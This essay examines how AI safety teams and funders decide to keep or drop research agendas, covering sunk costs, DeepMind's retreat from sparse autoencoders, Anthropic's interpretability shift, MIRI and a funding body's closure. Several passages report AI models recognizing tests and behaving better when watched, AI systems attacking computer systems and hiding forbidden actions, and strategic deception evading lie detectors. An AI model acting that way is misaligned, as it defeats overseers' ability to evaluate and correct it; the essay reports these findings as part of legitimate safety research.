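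The third remedy is to give the decision to people whose own work is not at stake. The evidence for it includes Elfenbein's advisors and the later chief executives in Guenzel's study, who had less to defend. Herrmann and colleagues also studied about 7,000 auctions on a German website that charged a fee for every bid. The more people had already paid in fees, the more likely they were to make an irrational decision. This effect was about half as large among bidders who let software place their bids, which Herrmann and colleagues attribute to the time, effort and emotion the software spared them. But bidders chose whether to use the software, so calmer people may have been more likely to use it.

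The person who decides whether to continue an agenda should probably not be the one running it day to day, although someone less involved also knows less about the work. A board member could decide after hearing the team's case and a critic's, or two organizations could review each other's agendas, if they can trust each other not to be lenient.

An organization can also reduce what its researchers would lose by reporting that their method has failed. If retraining the nonprofit's staff would take four months anyway, promising to employ them during those months adds little to the budget and makes an honest report less frightening. The promise won't help a researcher whose reputation depends on the method.

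### AI models as judges

The changed-past test is easy to run with an AI model, because the model has no salary or career that depends on a research agenda, and an organization can ask it the same question hundreds of times with one detail changed.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, did this with Jev, a model that makes quick decisions by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of answers. They used Arkes and Blumer's question about investing in a plane project, and a rewritten version of it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 answers, whether or not the company had already spent money. Most of Arkes and Blumer's participants had agreed to finish the plane.

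The past spending still affected Jev's probabilities. In the original version, the average probability it gave to investing rose from 1 percent to about 6 or 7 percent, depending on the order of the answers. In the rewritten version, it rose from zero to a little over 9 percent. An organization that looked only at the chosen answer would miss this shift, which could matter in a closer case or where software acts only when a probability passes some threshold.

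Because Jev rejected the investment even when nothing had been spent, the experiment can't show whether it would recommend finishing a worthwhile project. A model that always recommended stopping would have scored just as well. Imperatrice and colleagues also used only two scenarios to test for sunk costs, and their other results give reason to distrust good performance on familiar questions. Jev answered a famous probability problem correctly all 500 times but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. In another task, reversing the order of the options reduced the share of answers choosing the more effective program from 99.6 percent to 65.6 percent. An organization that consults such a model should leave out past spending and ask the question with the options in both orders.

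Avoiding a bias is also easier than judging which research is worth doing. On the proposals in *TASTE*, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions, which is closer to choosing between agendas.

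Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. However, there were so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

The comparison with people was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, someone replying for its creators agreed that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They added that Fable 5 improved when given more computing power to think, though other models did not. The benchmark also measures only agreement with other researchers, who could share a mistaken preference.

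A model is safer to use where people can check its work. An organization might ask a model to check the organization's estimate of the harm from delay for errors, or to propose an experiment that would settle whether the organization's method works. *TASTE* gives evidence that organizations shouldn't let a model choose the agenda.

### Quitting too soon

Most of these tests detect teams that stay too long. A funder who applies them only to current applicants will miss teams that gave up too early, because those teams have stopped applying. Some of the farmers sold too early, and a safety team that disbands too early may be hard to reassemble.

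The funder should therefore ask the same questions of a team that wants to leave its agenda. The team should be able to say what it learned, whether the results had reached its trigger, and what it would lose by staying another six months. A new leader who drops an agenda should be able to explain why the previous reasons for it no longer hold. If a team said it would abandon a method after six bad results, it departs from its trigger by quitting after two or by continuing after ten.

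How sure the funder should be before ending a grant depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose that ending an inert team's grant gains 10 units, while ending a rational waiter's grant loses 20. The funder should end the grant only if the chance of inertia is above two-thirds. A single missed trigger puts that chance at 75 percent, which is just enough. If a rationally waiting team would be so hard to rebuild that ending its grant loses 60 units, the chance has to be above about 86 percent. In that case, the funder should order a review and keep paying after one miss, but stop after a second independent miss, which puts the chance at 90 percent.

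Penalties for missed triggers can also backfire. If a funder ends the grant of every team that misses a trigger, teams will learn to write triggers they can't miss. A funder who wants honest triggers has to let some teams override theirs, provided each explains its reasons in writing and someone outside the team agrees.

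## Decisions to stay or switch in AI safety

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on one technique, compared it with simpler ones, and then largely put it aside. The team explained its reasons at each stage, so an outsider can apply several of the tests to its decision.

The technique was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An AI model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that seem to mix many concepts together. Researchers train an SAE, which is a separate network, to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary, hoping that each entry will stand for one concept a person can recognize.

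In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. For months the team judged its progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of entries. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), later wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he didn't think he had learned a lot from this work in the first half of 2024.

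No score on this measure would have given the team a reason to stop, because nobody knew how small the error had to be or what new uses a slightly better SAE would have. Judged by the information test, those months were a poor way to find out whether to continue, however good the engineering was.

### Trying the method on a real task

The team then asked whether SAEs could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported comparing SAEs with a *linear probe* at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised by a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activations, using weights learned from labeled examples.

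Smith and colleagues trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

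The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A classifier that used a single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, and it also did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

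SAEs also lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones.

The SAEs did help check the data. An entry that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have identified those examples just by detecting questions. Smith and colleagues fixed this flaw before comparing the methods. The fix also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that simpler methods can also find such flaws.

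Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found their result disheartening but did not think it justified a change in research priorities by itself. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) across many classification datasets, and other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behavior. The DeepMind team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and kept SAEs as one tool among others. It said it might return to fundamental research on SAEs if it found an especially important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

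Several weak results together can justify a decision that one alone cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that SAEs would beat simpler tools in 60 percent of such comparisons if they were the breakthrough people hoped for, and in 20 percent if they were not. Each loss then halves the odds that SAEs are that breakthrough. If the odds start even, one loss lowers the probability to 33 percent, and four independent losses lower it to 6 percent. The real results were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both of the classification studies.

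The people involved had hopes for SAEs, but their attachment evidently didn't control the final decision. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the Kantamneni study, reports that its writers "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising early results kept disappearing when they tried harder to find a strong competitor. They looked for the competitor anyway and published what they found. Smith and colleagues likewise published the opposite of what they had predicted. We can infer little from this about whether attachment delayed the decision in the earlier months.

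Some of those months may not have been excess delay. SAEs were new, and if an early version had failed, anyone could have blamed that version rather than the method. In 2025, the team had to retrain its SAEs on chat data to ensure a fair comparison. A better measure would probably have shortened the delay by less than six months.

### Did the tests measure the right thing?

Some interpretability researchers thought the harmful-request task was a bad test of what SAEs are for. Even a perfect dictionary might lose to a linear probe, because harmful intent could depend on hundreds of concepts and a classifier limited to 20 would miss most of them. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts.

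A linear probe also needs labeled examples of what it is meant to detect. People hoped that SAEs would help when no such examples exist, either because nobody has thought of the problem yet or because the data can't separate it from something else. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. A researcher who can interpret the SAE's features could switch off the ones about gender without collecting new data. This has worked in practice, although deleting gendered words from the text also works well.

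Smith and colleagues accepted part of the objection. In hindsight, they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, and they couldn't tell whether their SAEs were bad or harmful intent wasn't a simple concept. But they replied that a major advance in interpretability shouldn't be so hard to find a use for. People need to detect harmful intent, and if SAEs can't isolate it, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason.

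I find the objection strong against the experiment and weaker against the decision.

If both classification studies are uninformative, the hypothetical calculation includes two losses instead of four and gives a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough, which is still low enough to justify reassigning most of a team. The decision was also narrower than people sometimes assume, because the team kept using SAEs for discovery, which is where they are valuable according to the objection.

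If the objection is right that a linear probe is just a classifier and involves no understanding of the model, the probe's success suggests that people need interpretability less often than they thought. A team that moved from SAEs to another way of decomposing models would then have responded to the weakness of SAEs but missed this broader implication.

### From one method to a whole strategy

The Google DeepMind team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would instead work on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measure its progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

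It gave three main reasons. Models had become capable enough to show behavior worth studying, such as recognizing when they were being tested. Progress on complete reverse-engineering, including the team's own, had been disappointing. And most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

Its leading example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. The method needed only one pair of prompts, yet it worked better for this purpose than SAEs, which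 had been under development for years.

Switching seems to have been fairly easy. Google DeepMind reported that its researchers' skills and tools transferred well to the new problems, and it didn't mind whether people still called the work mechanistic interpretability. A team that defined itself by its method would have found the switch harder. But this report comes from the people who chose the new direction, so they have a reason to defend it.

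Under the new strategy, the team aims to drop an exploratory direction unless there is a good sign within two weeks that it is working. The team recommends fixing this review period in advance, checking in with someone outside the project, and allowing at most one extension, also of fixed length. This comes close to a written exit trigger, and it addresses the problem that nobody can prove an open-ended project has failed.

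A strict rule of this kind would have ended some good projects. Google DeepMind itself describes one, supervised by Lindsey, that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because it has early access to new models and a good instinct for promising questions. That may be true, but a team with poor instincts would probably also claim to have good ones.

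Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. A team can therefore hit its trigger, or stay safely above it, for reasons unrelated to its real goal.

### Anthropic and the return to neurons

Anthropic kept working on SAEs for longer. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that turns activations directly into text. The paper credited SAEs with teaching researchers a great deal but noted that their output was still complex. A month later, *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

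In December the company's interpretability team described a change much like DeepMind's. Its main project had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had shifted substantially toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons had more to do with new needs than with a failed method. Models were doing more of their thinking without writing it down, so people could catch fewer problems by reading what the models wrote. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to investigate why. In the two-agenda example, this corresponds to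 a rise in the value of agenda B, which can justify switching even if agenda A is doing as well as ever.

The announcement dates don't establish that Anthropic was a year slower than DeepMind to switch. Lindsey wrote that the priorities had changed over the past year, and his team had done the work on test awareness before DeepMind presented it as an example to follow. Organizations announce a change when they are ready to describe it, which may be long after it began. The two teams may also have had different skills and different access to models, and so different switching costs.

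Meanwhile, other researchers were questioning why the field had needed SAEs. The obvious way to study a network is to look at what each of its simple units, called neurons, does. Researchers had largely given this up because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network without enough neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If so, researchers had to separate those concepts, and SAEs were a way to do it.

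In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including himself, had misread the evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and this circuit introduced the idea of superposition. It was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw. He now thinks it was ordinary generalization.

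Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the old image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data. In a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many of the rest had started with a single idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

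He calls this a working hypothesis, and other researchers have pursued it too. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with as few active parts using neurons as using SAEs. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic tested three standard objections to using neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*: that they respond to unrelated inputs, that concepts change form from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

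Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron became active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but it added the word "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts involved many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related ideas.

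In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) described neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the paper's sparsity figures came from one model. After measuring 23 models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, there might be too many to read.

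The practical test that SAEs failed also applies to neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, though they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped to find hidden behavior. If losing to a linear probe was a reason to give up on SAEs, the detection result is also a reason to give up on neurons, but a somewhat weaker one because neurons need no extra training.

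These results give Google DeepMind little reason to return to SAEs, since SAEs are meant to untangle a network's features and aren't needed if those features aren't tangled. But the team also listed superposition among its reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach. If Cammarata is right, that reason is much weaker, though others remain, such as the way networks compensate when researchers disable a part. Because the team published its reasons, anyone can now ask which of them still hold.

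The neuron story may also be a case of a field quitting too soon. Cammarata and his colleagues published the circuit in 2020, and he reassessed it six years later. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because he relied on newer models and better tools. Still, people had built a large research program on an idea whose original example, to his knowledge, nobody had matched. The theory of rationalization predicts that those who first made a claim will be slow to revise it. Cammarata revised his in public, but others may have reconsidered and kept quiet, or not reconsidered at all.

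### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was working on the theory of AI alignment long before today's AI systems existed. In 2017 it began new research directions, most of which it kept secret. In its December 2020 strategy update, it reported that this work had largely failed, meaning that its research leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main effort. They had no replacement ready and began looking for one.

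In January 2024, MIRI announced a new strategy that put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. MIRI explained that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and policymakers had become more willing to listen.

MIRI took about three years to admit failure and three more to settle on a new strategy. The first period is hard to judge. The team could learn whether its ideas worked only by trying them, which is a good reason to continue for a while, but because the work was secret, few outsiders could tell when the results had become bad enough to justify stopping. MIRI kept the work secret because it worried that its discoveries might speed up dangerous AI. An organization that keeps its research secret for this reason needs a reviewer it can trust with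 the details.

The second period may contain less delay than it appears to, depending on what MIRI could have switched to. Leaving a failed project is worthwhile only if something better is available, even if that is just returning the money. Few politicians were interested in AI catastrophe in 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If advocacy became the better choice only after that statement, the delay was about eight months. Even that overstates it, because Yudkowsky had already called for a worldwide halt in *Time* magazine in March 2023.

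A critic could reply that MIRI might have helped create public concern earlier instead of waiting for it. Estimates of the excess delay depend mostly on whether one believes this, and the updates cannot settle the question.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund funded small and early AI safety projects, among others. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, when its managers decided to close it in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives the reasons, mostly as the personal views of the fund's lead.

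The managers wanted to step back, and they thought donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. Several had other work that seemed more useful, including Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that one of them had started. The lead also doubted that full-time grantmakers learn enough about the work they fund. Some of the grants he liked best were legally awkward for the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over time he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the host.

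The decision was partly a response to new evidence about other sources of funding. In 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety. By 2026, several did, and AI company employees were expected to give away billions of dollars. This made the fund easier to replace and the managers' time more valuable elsewhere. The announcement doesn't claim that small grants had stopped working.

EA Funds' launch of the Transformative AI Fund on the same day supports this reading. The new fund had a new full-time team and much the same purpose as the old one. Starting another fund to make small, early grants would have made little sense if the evidence had turned against them. The old managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money (about $2.8 million), and about $0.9 million went to the new fund. The new fund took a different name because the old fund's record reflected the judgment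 of people who were leaving.

The closure happened mainly because people left, and the change in the field made leaving easier. Most of the strategy stayed in place under new people. This was close to a real-life fresh-start test, since newcomers looked at an existing activity and chose to continue it. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new head was hired to run this kind of fund and the old lead is advising it.

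The former lead wrote that grantmakers find it hard to reorient quickly, partly because of past commitments to the community. He described this inertia as a general problem of the job. The announcement doesn't give a date for when the managers first thought of leaving, so readers can't calculate how long they delayed.

The new fund will have trouble writing an exit trigger because it expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest. If it hopes for one great success in every 50 grants, and is as good as it hopes, it still has a 36 percent chance of making 50 grants without one. That chance falls below 5 percent only after about 150 grants. At the old fund's average pace, making that many would take about 20 months, plus however long it takes for a success to become visible. The fund has promised quarterly reports and asked people to judge it by them, but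 for the first year or two the reports can show how quickly it answers applicants and what it funds, and very little about whether it chooses well.

### Which decisions become public

All these organizations changed something, which is largely why written accounts of them exist. An organization usually writes about its strategy only when it changes course and has to explain the change to its staff, funders and applicants.

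Outsiders can get a badly distorted picture of the field if organizations publicly explain changes in strategy more often than decisions to stay. Suppose 100 organizations review their strategies in a year, and 20 change while 80 don't. If 15 of those that change publish their reasons but only 4 of those that stay do, 79 percent of the 19 published statements will describe a change. An outsider might conclude that the field adapts quickly, even though four-fifths of the organizations kept their strategies. The high share that stayed wouldn't show that the field is stuck either, since many of the 80 may have been right to stay.

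The published delays are also probably too short, because a delay can be announced only after it ends, and the longest ones are still running and uncounted. Announcements are also selective. A director who leaves an agenda because the staff are tired of it can truthfully mention a new result as well, and readers will remember the result.

Outsiders can't observe motives, and the public record of these cases gives no good evidence about whether bias caused any of the delays. The changed-past and symmetry tests can't be run from announcements alone, because they need private forecasts or people willing to answer hypothetical questions.

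A funder could correct some of the distortion by asking every grantee each year whether they are keeping their agenda and what result would have made them drop it. The answers from those who stayed would be the most valuable, particularly after a year like 2026, when forecasts changed so much.

Google DeepMind's strategy post suggests what a good answer would contain, because its claims can be checked against a new forecast. The team wants its work to produce results within about ten years, gives particular weight to work that would help if powerful AI arrives in two to five years, and argues that frequent feedback would be worth having even if powerful AI were twenty years away. Shorter timelines would barely affect the case for two-week reviews, but they would weaken the case for a project due to produce results in year eight. Lindsey's eighteen-month horizon can be checked in the same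 way. It runs from December 2026 to June 2028, and under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably have arrived before then.
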